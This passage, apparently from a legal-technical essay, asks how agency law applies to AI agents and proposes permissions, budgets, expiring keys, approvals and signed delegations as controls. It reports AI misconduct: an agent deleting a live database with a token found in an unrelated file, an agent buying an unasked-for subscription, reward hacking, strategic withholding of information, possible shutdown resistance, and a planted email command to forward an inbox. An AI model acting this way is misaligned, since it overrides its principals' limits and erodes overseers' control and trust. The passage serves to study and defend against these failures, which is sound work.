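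Only lawful instructions bind an agent. Under § 8.09, the investor's AI agent has no duty to break into a data centre or lie to a vendor, even if that is the cheapest way to get more machines. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a seller who tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as "well-maintained". A human agent would refuse partly for fear of losing her licence, while an AI agent would refuse only if someone had built it to. But even a law-abiding AI agent could spend the whole $50 million on computing power, because buying it is legal.

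Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose designing AI agents to refuse to act illegally, even when doing so would advance their principals' goals. They call this design law-following AI, and The Regulatory Review describes it as meant for high-stakes settings. The law would place duties directly on the AI agent, without necessarily making it a legal person. Models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, and future ones might look up which law applies, follow changes to it and ask for help with hard cases. Developers would therefore not have to turn every statute into code.

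Law-following AI goes further than § 8.09, which releases an agent from an unlawful instruction but depends on the agent to notice and refuse. It would also stop an AI agent that chose an illegal shortcut nobody had asked for. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains the aim as avoiding "AI henchmen", which would put their principals' instructions above the law. It also criticises work in this area for relying on the common law and ignoring other traditions, such as civil and religious law. That matters when an AI agent buys in several countries, because the same purchase may be legal in one and forbidden in another. The proposal still does not cover the investor's case, because the law rarely limits how much of an ordinary commodity one buyer may acquire, with exceptions such as competition law.

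Kolt's principle of inclusivity goes further: AI agents should serve a wider range of interests and values than those of their users. He thinks it a mistake to aim for "single-minded loyalty", because even a user with no bad intentions can harm others through a loyal agent. For example, an AI agent running an online shop might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods whose production does terrible environmental damage. Trustees are a partial legal model for inclusivity, since they may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. Under this principle, the investor's AI agent might leave some capacity for a hospital that needs it, or at least raise the matter before buying the last of it.

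But a trustee knows who the beneficiaries are. Kolt leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve, how it should weigh them, and whether the company that built it may include its own interests. An AI agent told to consider society's interests has a mandate even vaguer than "make $1 million", and no principal it can ask for clarification. Somebody must decide how much weight the hospital gets against the investor. In practice that will often be the developer, which would gain more power even though its influence is the hardest for users to see. Users would also find it harder to object when an AI agent spends their money on a cause they do not share, as the agent that paid extra for a phonograph did.

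The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, takes a more modest approach. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumers' AI agents to work under a user's documented, revocable and "scope-limited" authorisation. An instruction to acquire as much as possible might not qualify, but the investor could easily write one that did by naming the $50 million as the scope. A ceiling that the investor could not raise would have to come from someone other than the principal, such as a legislature that required a licence for purchases above a certain size.

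## Where the comparison with human agents fails

The survey case has mostly treated the firm's AI agent as a human agent, which made the rules easier to apply. But courts made those rules for people, who can consent, own money and worry about losing their jobs. Software can do none of these things, and it also lacks the legal status an agent needs.

### Instruments, "at present"

Only a person can be a principal or an agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement counts individuals and governments as persons, along with any organisation or other entity that has "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". A Delaware company qualifies because Delaware's company law gives it that capacity, but a dog does not qualify.

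Comment e to that section classes software with the dog. Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that, under the comment, no program can be a principal or an agent, and that programs are, "[a]t present", instrumentalities of the people who use them. The drafters relied on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who gave four reasons why a programmed machine can't be an agent: it owes no duties, it can't be sued, it has no interests of its own, and it has no will, because it only responds to its programming and inputs.

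Powell thinks the comment is out of date. The drafters had in mind automated systems, which perform complex functions in predictable settings, whereas newer systems can deal with events that nobody planned for. Powell would recognise these newer systems as persons in agency law. Powell thereby answers Sommer's point about will, and the argument looks stronger now that a coding agent can find a token in an unrelated file and work out how to use it, but it does not show that software has interests of its own. Sommer's other two reasons are circular, since whether something can owe duties or be sued depends on whether the law has made it a person. As Mik points out, legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision and not from computing power.

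According to Mik, DeMott argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and the legal agent of neither, however independently it works. Agency requires a continuing relationship that two persons have agreed to, and the agent needs assets because it is liable for losses it causes. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement twenty years earlier, also warns against borrowing selected parts of agency law for software, because its terms could lose the rules that give them meaning. The warning applies to anyone who calls an AI agent "loyal", since for a human agent that word implies a duty, a remedy and a person who can be sued.

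Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the opposite view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Desai and Riedl quote their argument that once such systems "wield significant amounts of executive power", nothing would be gained by denying them legal personality. Matthew Scherer, writing in 2018, also looked to agency law for rules on who should be responsible for autonomous systems. Desai and Riedl reply that companies would use their software's personality to limit their own liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. That objection is strong unless the law also required somebody to fund the new legal person, since a claimant could not recover damages from a defendant without money.

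Other scholars doubt that agency is the right framework. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that bots follow their programs without exercising judgement, which would leave no decision to assess under agency law. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date. Shawn Bayern found a way to avoid the question through company law. As Powell explains, some US statutes allow a person to set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and leave it with no members. The company would be a legal person run by the software, at least until the state amended its statute. Simon Chesterman accepted in 2020 that most legal systems could create a new kind of legal person for AI, but thought the usual arguments did not show that they should.

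In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. She points out that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible for it. She therefore treats enforcement as the real problem. This seems right, because making the survey firm's AI agent a legal person would not give it money to repay the $240.

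### Consent and money

A human agent has to agree to act for the principal. This makes it fair to hold her to an agent's duties and gives her a chance to refuse. For example, a buyer whose sister runs the cloud vendor can turn the job down or disclose the relationship. An AI agent starts when someone launches it. If it writes "I agree to act only in your interests", that statement binds nobody. The user's agreement is usually with the company that provides the software, and Desai and Riedl expect that company's terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms already do.

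An AI agent's lack of consent weakens the duty to account and the ban on self-dealing, because both are obligations that an agent has to take on. It matters less for authority, since the firm can impose a $500 cap whether or not the agent accepts it. The principal can still give or withhold consent, as when a user decides whether to let her shopping agent earn a commission.

Agency law also often expects the agent to pay, sometimes even on a contract that the principal authorised. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent can become liable on such a contract when the third party knows there is a principal but not who it is (§ 6.02), or does not know that there is one (§ 6.03). In both cases the third party is relying at least partly on the agent's ability to pay. If an AI agent orders goods without naming its user, the vendor cannot rely on the agent in this way. Payment cards solve most of this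 problem in online shopping, and Desai and Riedl think a card is better evidence of a buyer's ability to pay than a human agent's word.

However, a card does not help the principal recover money from the AI agent. Human agents can be bankrupt too, but a judgment against an AI agent would always be worthless. This weakens the duty to account and the ban on self-dealing, the two rules whose usual remedy is repayment.

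One possible solution is to give AI agents their own money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Developers would then have built in the problem that agency law is meant to address. The objection does not apply to an insurance policy or compensation fund that the AI agent cannot control and has no reason to protect.

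### Nothing to lose

Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) all weaken when the agent is software. Incentives work through self-interest, as when an employer ties pay to results or a court makes disloyalty expensive. According to Desai and Riedl, a human agent who exceeds her authority may face criminal penalties, and a disloyal one may owe punitive damages. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that people also care about their reputations, future income and relationships. By contrast, Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that "robots don't necessarily care about money".

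Enforcement has the same weakness, since fines and prison sentences don't deter a model. Kolt adds that shutting down an AI agent may be costly if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent resists. He also thinks that incentives often address the wrong fault. They are aimed at bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches herself at the shareholders' expense, but an AI customer service agent that misstates a policy in an unfamiliar situation may only be incompetent.

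Developers can also shape a model's behaviour without relying on fear, by scoring what it does in reinforcement learning. Desai and Riedl warn against thinking of a negative score as pain, but training can work without pain. It can make a model more likely to ask before it buys, and it does so before anyone has lost money. It also affects every copy of the model, whereas dismissing one dishonest buyer deters only people who hear about it. Huang and colleagues used such training to make a model refuse far fewer legitimate requests without leaking more information.

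Training still cannot fully replace the fear of a lawsuit. A user harmed by an AI agent's disloyalty usually cannot retrain it, and the developer may never hear of the problem. Developers can also reward only what they can measure, and Kolt cites research showing that more capable agents often exploit flaws in those measurements. ROME mined cryptocurrency during its reinforcement learning. A human agent who fears a lawsuit has a reason to avoid tricks that nobody has thought to forbid, but the good behaviour an AI agent learns in training may not extend to such tricks.

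It may also be wrong to assume that software has no motives. According to Kolt, there is limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest. If they do, the old conflict of interest between agent and principal will return, but fines and dismissal will still have little effect. Kolt warns that making an AI agent care about its own freedom, so that punishment would work, could give it a reason to resist being shut down.

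For most users, stopping an AI agent is easier than dismissing an employee. The survey firm can cancel the access key without notice or severance pay. But the next session may run the same model with the same faults, so canceling the key protects the firm only until it uses that model again.

Penalties can still influence the companies involved. Kolt notes that AI developers may be very sensitive to reputational damage and might train their systems accordingly. Desai and Riedl add that sellers and banks can refuse to deal with an AI agent that causes too many returns and disputed charges. This gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes that users notice, but a user who unknowingly pays $25 too much because the deployer earns a commission will not dispute the charge. An AI agent's lack of fear therefore weakens the ban on self-dealing most, because a human agent has to worry that someone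 will eventually discover a hidden gain.

### What the agent believed and what the firm knew

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear whether a model believes anything. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, argues that this matters less than it seems, because legal intent has never simply meant a person's inner state. Courts routinely infer intent, attribute it to someone or treat it as a useful fiction, and they decide what companies intended even though a company has no mind. This argument supports judging an AI agent's purchases by what a competent person would have understood, but it helps less with the rule about agents who privately expect the principal to object.

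Apparent authority depends on the third party's belief that the agent is authorized, so the doctrine still works if the third party is a person. If the third party is a vendor whose order desk is also software, perhaps nobody on either side holds any belief about the agent's authority. A court could then ask what a reasonable vendor would have concluded from the information its system received.

The rule that a principal is taken to know what its agent has learned also causes difficulty when the agent is software. Suppose one of the firm's customers writes in the survey that a charger caught fire. The AI agent reads this while counting satisfaction scores, but reports only that 81% of customers are happy. Six months later, another charger injures someone, who sues the firm. If a human analyst had read the answer, the firm might have trouble claiming it didn't know about the danger.

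DeMott uses this rule to show what recognising AI agents as legal agents would mean. Mik reports that DeMott thinks such recognition could "simplify litigation" by reducing the legal effects of a system's opacity. A claimant who could show that the AI agent knew about the fire would not have to prove that anyone at the firm had heard of it. Mik is wary, because companies could be taken to know everything their software had processed or could have inferred. The rule was made for human knowledge, and researchers find it hard to extract what a model "knows" from its weights.

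A court could avoid much of this difficulty by counting only what the AI agent read during the task. The customer's answer about the fire would count if the agent opened the survey file, which a log would record. A news story about faulty chargers that the model may have seen during training would not count, because the firm did not supply it and has no practical way to find it. Counting neither would be too generous to the firm, which could then have software read all its complaints without being treated as knowing what they said.

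If the firm is responsible for what its AI agent reads, it needs the agent to report what matters. The duty to account, in its wider sense of telling the principal what it needs to know, is only partly easier to enforce against an AI agent than against a human one. Desai and Riedl think software can be required to inform its principal with "little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has a great deal. That is true of an automatic notice after every payment, but less true when the agent must pick out the one important answer among 2,000. Kolt also cites research in which AI systems strategically withheld information.

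### Too many actions to follow

A principal's right to give new instructions during a job is useful only if the principal can follow what the agent is doing. Agency law does not require perfect control. Kolt quotes a comment to § 1.01 that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Still, a human buyer usually works slowly enough for a manager to step in, whereas PocketOS lost its live database to an AI agent in nine seconds.

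Kolt objects to relying on monitoring because an AI agent may act too fast for humans to follow, and a single system can deal with enormous numbers of people at once. Some of its work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is also hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt cites three law professors who see a basic contradiction in asking humans to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses, and people may trust the arrangement too much. Even good monitoring identifies a problem without preventing it.

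The objection is less serious for records than for intervention. If an AI agent takes 2,000 steps, reading the whole log at ten seconds a step takes over five and a half hours, but the firm can instead search it for payments, new accounts and copies of the customer table. In the survey case, a search would quickly find the $240 subscription. An employer has no comparable record of an employee's day. Desai and Riedl also think monitoring is feasible, and criticise Kolt for describing technical ways to monitor agents and then doubting that they can work.

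Software can give a principal much better records than a human agent does, so in this respect the duty to account becomes stronger. But Kolt is right that the records may come too late, since even a perfect log of a deletion does not restore the data. An AI agent's speed therefore weakens the duty to stay within authority, unless something makes the agent pause before a serious step.

### Nobody to question afterwards

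A human agent is still the same person after the job ends. When Cissé wanted to know where his money had gone, the court could order Madou Diene to explain the payments. An agent can also lose her reputation if she is dishonest, and she must keep a former principal's secrets when she works for someone else.

The survey firm's AI agent may no longer exist in any useful sense by the time somebody questions the subscription, because the session has ended and the deployer may have replaced the model. A new model can read the old one's log and suggest an explanation, but it did not make the purchase. And if 500 sessions of one model worked for different firms that Friday, it makes little sense to ask which one was untrustworthy, since they probably share the same tendencies.

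When an AI agent's session ends, this weakens the duty to account, which relies on someone who can explain a payment, and duties that continue after the job, such as confidentiality. The company that ran the agent will usually still exist, so those duties would have to rest with it. The company would also need to keep the evidence, because a court cannot get testimony from a session that has ended.

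An expert could repeat an AI agent's disputed purchase many times, with and without the vendor's credit, to see whether the credit changed the decision. Nobody could test Diene this way, because he could not be put back in the position he was in before each payment, this time with nothing to gain. The test would need the same model version, instructions, files and tools. If the deployer has deleted any of these, the expert may be testing a different agent.

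### The law as a specification

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and ask how computer science can achieve the same results. They do not try to impose an agent's legal duties on software, an aim that these failures would defeat. Lee, by contrast, would adapt agency law itself, partly because developers and deployers also instruct the AI agent.

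In an earlier review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Mik asks whether people should speak of software's "loyalty" and "conflicts of interest" at all, or of badly defined objectives, sloppy prompts and bad programming. The engineering approach is appealing partly because an engineer can work on those faults without deciding whether software can owe a duty.

Desai and Riedl give the example of Marla, a historian who asks an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory. She has given it her card details but no price limit. It finds a rare book whose cheapest copy costs $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (Amazon listed a book about flies at about that price in 2011.) The AI agent orders the book, but the price exceeds Marla's credit limit, so the card company's system declines the charge.

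This control does not depend on the AI agent's consent or fear. Nobody has to recover $24 million from the agent, because the money never leaves Marla's account. The check is as fast as the order and works equally well if a thousand copies of the agent try to buy the book. Similar controls could help third parties. A shop's system could require proof of who the buyer is and how much the agent may spend, whereas agency law mostly relies on human agents to give such information honestly. Desai and Riedl's reply is convincing for the failures involving consent, assets, fear and speed, wherever a harmful action has to pass through a system that can block it.

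But the card company compared the price with Marla's credit limit, which exists mainly to protect the lender, without considering whether she wanted the book. If the limit had been $10,000 and the book had cost $9,000, the order would have gone through whether Marla would have been horrified or had a research grant for it. The same weakness let the survey firm's AI agent buy a $240 subscription under a $500 cap.

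A specification is useful when engineers can tell whether they have met it, as they can with a $500 spending limit. They cannot test in the same way whether a system does only what its principal would reasonably want, because the answer depends on the task and on facts about the principal. Riedl and Desai recognised in their earlier paper that incomplete instructions are a problem in both computer science and law. Agency law lets the agent decide at the time and a court judge the decision later, when it knows much more. If the agent was wrong, the agent can be made to pay. With software, the court can only decide which person or company bears the loss, so more of the judgement has to be made before the purchase.

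Another AI model could provide some of that judgement. The AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests was reliable, but the researchers had listed the forbidden actions in advance, which users don't do for a task like a survey due on Friday. Without a list, a second model might still flag a subscription for later jobs as unrelated to the survey. It would be far less useful for an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million, because competent people would disagree about which risks the user had accepted.

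To catch mistakes early, Desai and Riedl also propose that an AI agent explain its plan before acting so that the user can object, according to The Regulatory Review. They want researchers to work out when an agent should clarify its authority at the start of a task and when it should confirm a particular step. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but a reporter said it bought the $31 eggs without consulting him. An agent that asked for confirmation at every step would also be tiresome to use.

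Asking Marla the most she would pay would have been enough. The user who wants $1 million would have to answer several questions, about acceptable losses, borrowing and the kinds of goods to sell. Software can prompt the principal for these answers, but an open-ended mandate remains unclear until the principal gives them.

| Rule | What survives | What fails | What would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
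| Actual authority | The principal's right to set limits, and an outside standard for judging whether an act fitted the task | An agent that pays for exceeding its authority, and timely judgement of an open-ended mandate | Limits that block an action in advance, a check of its purpose, and questions to the principal when the task is unclear |
| Apparent authority | The principal's responsibility for what it led a third party to believe | A human belief to assess when both sides use software, and an agent to hold liable when the principal is unknown | Reliable proof of who the principal is and what the AI agent may do |
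| Duty to account | Separate property and records, which can be more complete than a human agent's | Repayment by the agent, and a continuing person who can explain a payment | Records the AI agent cannot alter, a stated purpose for each payment, and a company or insurer that repays losses |
| Ban on self-dealing | The ban on undisclosed gains, and the principal's power to consent to them | An agent that has agreed to be loyal and fears losing its profit | Duties on the companies behind the AI agent, checks for anything it has kept, and tests of whether rewards change its choices |

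## Building the duties into permissions, budgets and records

An employer who cannot watch a purchasing employee all day relies partly on the employee's fear of being fired. A firm that uses an AI agent has to block improper purchases instead. It can do this because a language model only produces text. To buy computing or open a file, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. The firm can add a check that refuses a request before it is carried out, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

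| Measure | What it receives | What it checks | What it blocks | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | The task and each requested action | Whether the task needs the action | Tools, files and recipients the task does not need | The duty to stay within authority (§ 8.09) |
| Separate budget | Each order and the total so far | Whether enough money is left | Spending over the cap | Obedience to spending limits, and separate property (§§ 8.09, 8.12) |
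| Expiring key | The key and the time | Whether the key is still valid | Access after the job | The end of authority (§ 3.09) |
| Approval threshold | A proposed action | Whether it crosses a set line | The action, until a person agrees | The duty to ask when authority is unclear |
| Outside records | Every request and its result | Nothing in advance | Nothing directly | The duty to account (§ 8.12) |
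| Signed delegation | A credential sent with the order | Signature, expiry date and limits | Orders outside the limits, if the vendor enforces them | Reliance on appearances (§ 2.03) |

### Servers that can refuse

Desai and Riedl think that such checks can restrain software more firmly than the law restrains people. They start from the application programming interface (API), a published format for requests between programs. When an AI agent orders a phonograph, it sends the shop's API the product number, an address and card details. The shop's software then asks the bank's API to confirm the buyer's identity and funds. If either API returns an error, the order fails. A request that leaves out a required field fails at once, whereas a court may deal with a human agent's misstatement months later.

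Merchants have long used institutions as intermediaries when trading with strangers. Banks' letters of credit let importers and exporters who have never met rely on payment, and Amazon does not give a buyer's card number to the independent sellers on its site. An AI agent that shops online benefits from these protections. Its user can also ask the bank for an alert on any payment above a set amount, such as $250, and dispute a charge afterwards. Desai and Riedl suggest that online commerce may end up holding AI agents to an agent's duties more strictly than it could hold a human.

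The survey firm needs its own check that can refuse an order before it reaches the cloud vendor. Desai and Riedl argue that wildly mistaken purchases are in nobody's interest, which is true of a $24 million book that the buyer can't pay for. But the vendor gains from the $240 subscription, and a deployer gains when its AI agent picks a seller that pays commission, so neither has much reason to build a check that would stop the sale.

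That check also has to cover everything the AI agent can do. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that some agents can run any command their user could run on a computer, so a check on a few named tools would miss much of what they do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys newer systems that place the check at a lower level, for instance on every request a web browser sends.

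### A rule for every tool call

The best-tested system of this kind is Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a program that compares each of an AI agent's tool calls with a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as the recipient of a message. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

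In their example, a user asks an AI agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service, so a language model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted command to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and returns the reason. The agent then posts the summary.

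A planted command could also mislead the language model that proposes the rules, so Progent does not let the model extend the agent's access by itself. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls beyond those the current rules allow, which a program called a solver checks exactly. Any other change needs approval. Under agency law, too, an agent can give up an option by itself but needs the principal to extend its authority.

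Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which planted commands try to redirect the AI agent. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the planted commands on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, their success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents still completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as they did without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate on AgentDojo was only 6.8% without Progent and fell to 0.5% with it.

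Both benchmarks measure attacks, but the survey firm's problem is an AI agent that exceeds its authority without being attacked. Progent would stop some of that too, since it blocks any unlisted call regardless of what prompted it, but these tests do not measure how much. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent cannot prevent harm done through permitted actions, as when a seller manipulates an agent into preferring its product among several valid ones. Progent also does not control what an agent writes in its answers. The guard in Liu's negotiation tests had a similar gap, since it stopped unapproved agreements but not leaks.

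*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that planted text might loosen them during an update. The approval step addresses the last problem if the approver is paying attention. The first two remain, because a solver can prove that new rules are narrower than the old ones but can't prove that either set matches what the user wanted.

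### Matching access to the task

Many services already limit what an outside program may do in a user's account, usually through a standard called OAuth. The user grants "scopes", such as permission to read files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a scope does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients, and does not expire when the task ends.

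El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, tried to base permissions on the user's task. A trusted program records the user's original request and sends it to the server that issues permissions. When the AI agent asks for a tool, a language model on that server compares the tool's name and description with the request, and the server grants the tool only if it seems suitable for the task. The AI agent cannot get extra access by describing the task differently, because the server has the user's own words.

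The researchers tested this on artificial tasks that needed one, two or three tools, mixed with requests for tools the task did not need.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the server granted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

The errors add up, because a task may fail if the server refuses even one tool. If the server has a 57% chance of granting each of three tools, and the decisions are independent, the agent gets all three only about 19% of the time (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues looked at the combined effect of the decisions and report that wrongful refusals reached 78% on the three-tool tasks. The server also let through some tools the tasks did not need.

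This test also used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better. On another set of three-tool tasks, which mostly spelled out their steps, the server granted 86% of the needed tools. So the method works better when the user has already said what to do than when the AI agent has to work it out, though people often want an agent so that they don't have to work it out themselves.

Newer work tries to make the permission as specific as the task. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts a general right to transfer money with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. In their system, giving the AI agent a task authorises only the operations the task implies. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same approach, gives the example of moving a quarter of one bank balance to another bank. No fixed scope could express that permission, because the amount depends on a balance that nobody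 knows in advance. The approach suits concrete tasks like these, but it is less suited to the survey firm's instruction, which does not imply any particular purchase.

AI agents also grant access to other AI agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the main agent to give each subagent only the tools and files its part of the job requires. In one case, the agents had to decide whether satellite images and legal documents justified a reported boundary change. The trained model gave its image, survey and legal analyst subagents much narrower access than the untrained model did, and the job still succeeded.

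### Budgets and keys that run out

Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. A rule that allows purchases of up to $500 would let through three purchases of $200. To cap total spending, a program has to keep a running total and refuse any order that would push it over the limit.

A prepaid account limits what an AI agent can spend. A survey firm could put $500 into an account in its own name and give the agent access to no other funds. An order for a $2,400 annual plan would then fail if the vendor required full payment upfront. If the vendor billed $200 a month, the first payment would go through, and the firm might still owe the remaining $2,200. A good budget check therefore counts the total an order commits the firm to pay, as well as what is due today.

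Limits also have to survive delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the kinds of data and X the combinations of actions that nobody may carry out. When one agent delegates to another, the two scopes combine as

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A subagent gets only the resources, actions and data that both its own scope and its parent agent's scope allow, and every ban in either scope applies. If the firm lets its AI agent read the customer table but not send email, and that agent tells a subagent to do both, the subagent can only read the table. If the firm bans combining customer data with public posting, no subagent can lift the ban.

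This rule narrows permissions but doesn't divide money, so four subagents could each receive the same $500 limit. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system also tracks the budget for the whole session, and its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents could each ask for the last $80 at the same moment and both get it.

A key set to expire on Friday night would end the AI agent's access to the customer table without anybody having to remember to cancel it. But if the analysis ran over into Saturday, the expiry would stop work that the firm still wanted. A key that lasted a month would avoid this but leave about three weeks of access that nobody needed. Ending access when the task ends is better, if the system can detect when that happens.

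Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary, rather than the AI agent, keeps the keys, checks each request and carries out the approved ones. The agent at PocketOS could delete the company's storage because it found a working token in an unrelated file. It could not have done so if an intermediary had held the token.

Published measurements of budgets and expiring keys seem to be scarce, but the case for them depends less on experiments than the case for Progent does, because an expired key does not work and an account with $80 cannot pay $2,400. Researchers still need to test how often these limits stop useful work.

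### When the agent has to ask

An approval threshold blocks certain actions until a person approves them, so the AI agent doesn't decide when to ask. In the AuthorizationBench tests, Zhang and colleagues found that agents which consulted the user overstepped less often, but those agents chose when to do so.

The firm then has to choose the alert's threshold. A $250 alert like the one Desai and Riedl mention would miss the $240 subscription. A $200 alert would catch it and let the $180 of computing through, but only by luck. Next quarter the computing might cost $230 and an unwanted subscription $19 a month, and the same alert would flag the computing and miss the subscription. Since the firm can't infer much about a purchase's purpose from its price, it may do better to require approval for certain kinds of action, such as recurring payments, deletions and sending data outside the firm.

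Progent's results suggest that approvals need not be frequent. Only 6% of the proposed changes to its rules would have extended the AI agent's access, and the rest needed no approval. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each extension, the planted commands never succeeded. The 1.0% result came from a setting that accepted every extension, to imitate a careless user. Careless approval therefore did little harm in that test, but the test did not cover extensions that a well-meaning agent might request for its own convenience.

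Less accurate systems would interrupt users far more often. If El Helou and colleagues' server passed its refusals to the user, a three-tool task would produce about 1.3 unnecessary questions on average (3 × 0.43), or about 65 a year for someone who ran 50 such tasks. To keep people from approving requests out of habit, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends written rules for common cases, with a person deciding only rare or sensitive ones.

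An approval request should disclose the material facts, just as ratification requires. A manager who has allowed $500 for cloud services will probably agree to "Spend $240 on cloud services?" She also needs to know that the money would buy a twelve-month subscription, mainly for later jobs, so the request should include that.

### Records outside the agent's reach

A record doesn't prevent any action, but it can support the agent's duty to account without relying on the agent's word. The program that checks each request is a good place to keep the record, because refused requests pass through it as well as completed ones. If the AI agent can't write to the record, it can't leave anything out of it. Such a record could supply most of a closing account, except the reasons for each purchase.

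*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) specifies one way to do this. It treats issuing a key, using it, recording each decision and cancelling the key as a single loop. Under the protocol, servers should also remove sensitive fields that the firm's policy withholds, and list what they removed. For the survey, the firm could withhold customers' names and addresses, which the analysis probably does not need. It would then have evidence that the AI agent never received them, which is a stronger assurance than a promise to delete them.

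When several agents are involved, the record has to connect them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* notes that if nobody can trace an action back to the original principal, the basis for the agent's authority becomes unclear. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a delegated task should reply by stating what it may do. For example, an accounting agent might reply that it has read-only access to two columns of one table. The user or the delegating agent can then correct a misunderstanding before work begins.

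### Credentials a vendor can check

So far, only the firm and its suppliers of software can see the limits. South and colleagues propose showing them to the third party, in three linked digital documents called tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person or firm, as when someone signs in to a website with a Google account.
- The agent-ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
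- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

The user signs in to an identity provider, registers the AI agent there and issues the delegation token. The agent presents the tokens to the vendor with its order. The vendor's software checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation has not expired and compares the order with the limits. The token can also include an address where the vendor reports what the agent did.

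South and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for apparent authority, because the vendor can check the agent's actual limits instead of relying on appearances. For the $2,400 plan, the signed token would be good evidence that the vendor had notice of the $500 cap, even if its software accepted the order.

The scheme has drawbacks. The user may have to authorise the AI agent separately with each service, and an identity provider such as Google could track what the agent does across all of them. The vendor also has to enforce limits that may reduce its sales.

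South and colleagues recommend that systems enforce limits on resources and treat written limits on the task as guidance, because ordinary language is too ambiguous to enforce by itself. Under their approach, a vendor could check "cloud services, $500, until Friday", but "only for this survey" would remain guidance for the AI agent. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't enforce the limit on purpose, which is the one the $240 subscription broke.

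Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. In the version Google first published, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for exact goods at an exact price. A user who wants the AI agent to buy something later, unsupervised, signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. South and colleagues' token covers whatever an agent may do with a service, while these mandates cover purchases and give the seller and the bank evidence of what the user agreed to. A cart mandate would require a person at the firm to approve the subscription, whereas an intent mandate for up to $500 of cloud services by Friday would let the agent buy it without further approval.

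### The subscription again

The $240 subscription would pass most of these checks. It keeps the total under $500, the key is still valid, and the payment is too small to trigger the $250 alert. El Helou and colleagues' server would compare the task, which allows the AI agent to buy cloud services, with the description of a tool for buying them. The vendor would see an order within the signed limits.

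A rule against subscriptions would stop the AI agent from buying one, but only if somebody thought to include subscriptions in the rules. A rule against paying for any service that continues after Friday is better, because it follows from the deadline and would also block other purchases. It would still allow the agent to buy a large bundle of computing credits that it could use before Friday but doesn't need.

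Progent blocks whatever the rules do not mention, which reduces the need for foresight. The firm would list what the analysis requires, such as reading the table and renting computing by the hour, and Progent would block a subscription because nobody had listed it. This works if the vendor offers hourly rental as a separate tool or the order states the type of purchase. If the agent has a single "buy" tool and the rule mentions only the price, the subscription goes through.

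The check could also hold back any order whose stated purpose is not the survey, but it would then have to identify which documents can change that purpose. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can inform a decision from a source that can grant permission. A manager's note about later surveys could authorise the subscription, while a vendor's brochure in the same folder could not, so the system has to record who wrote each document.

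### The cost of tight limits

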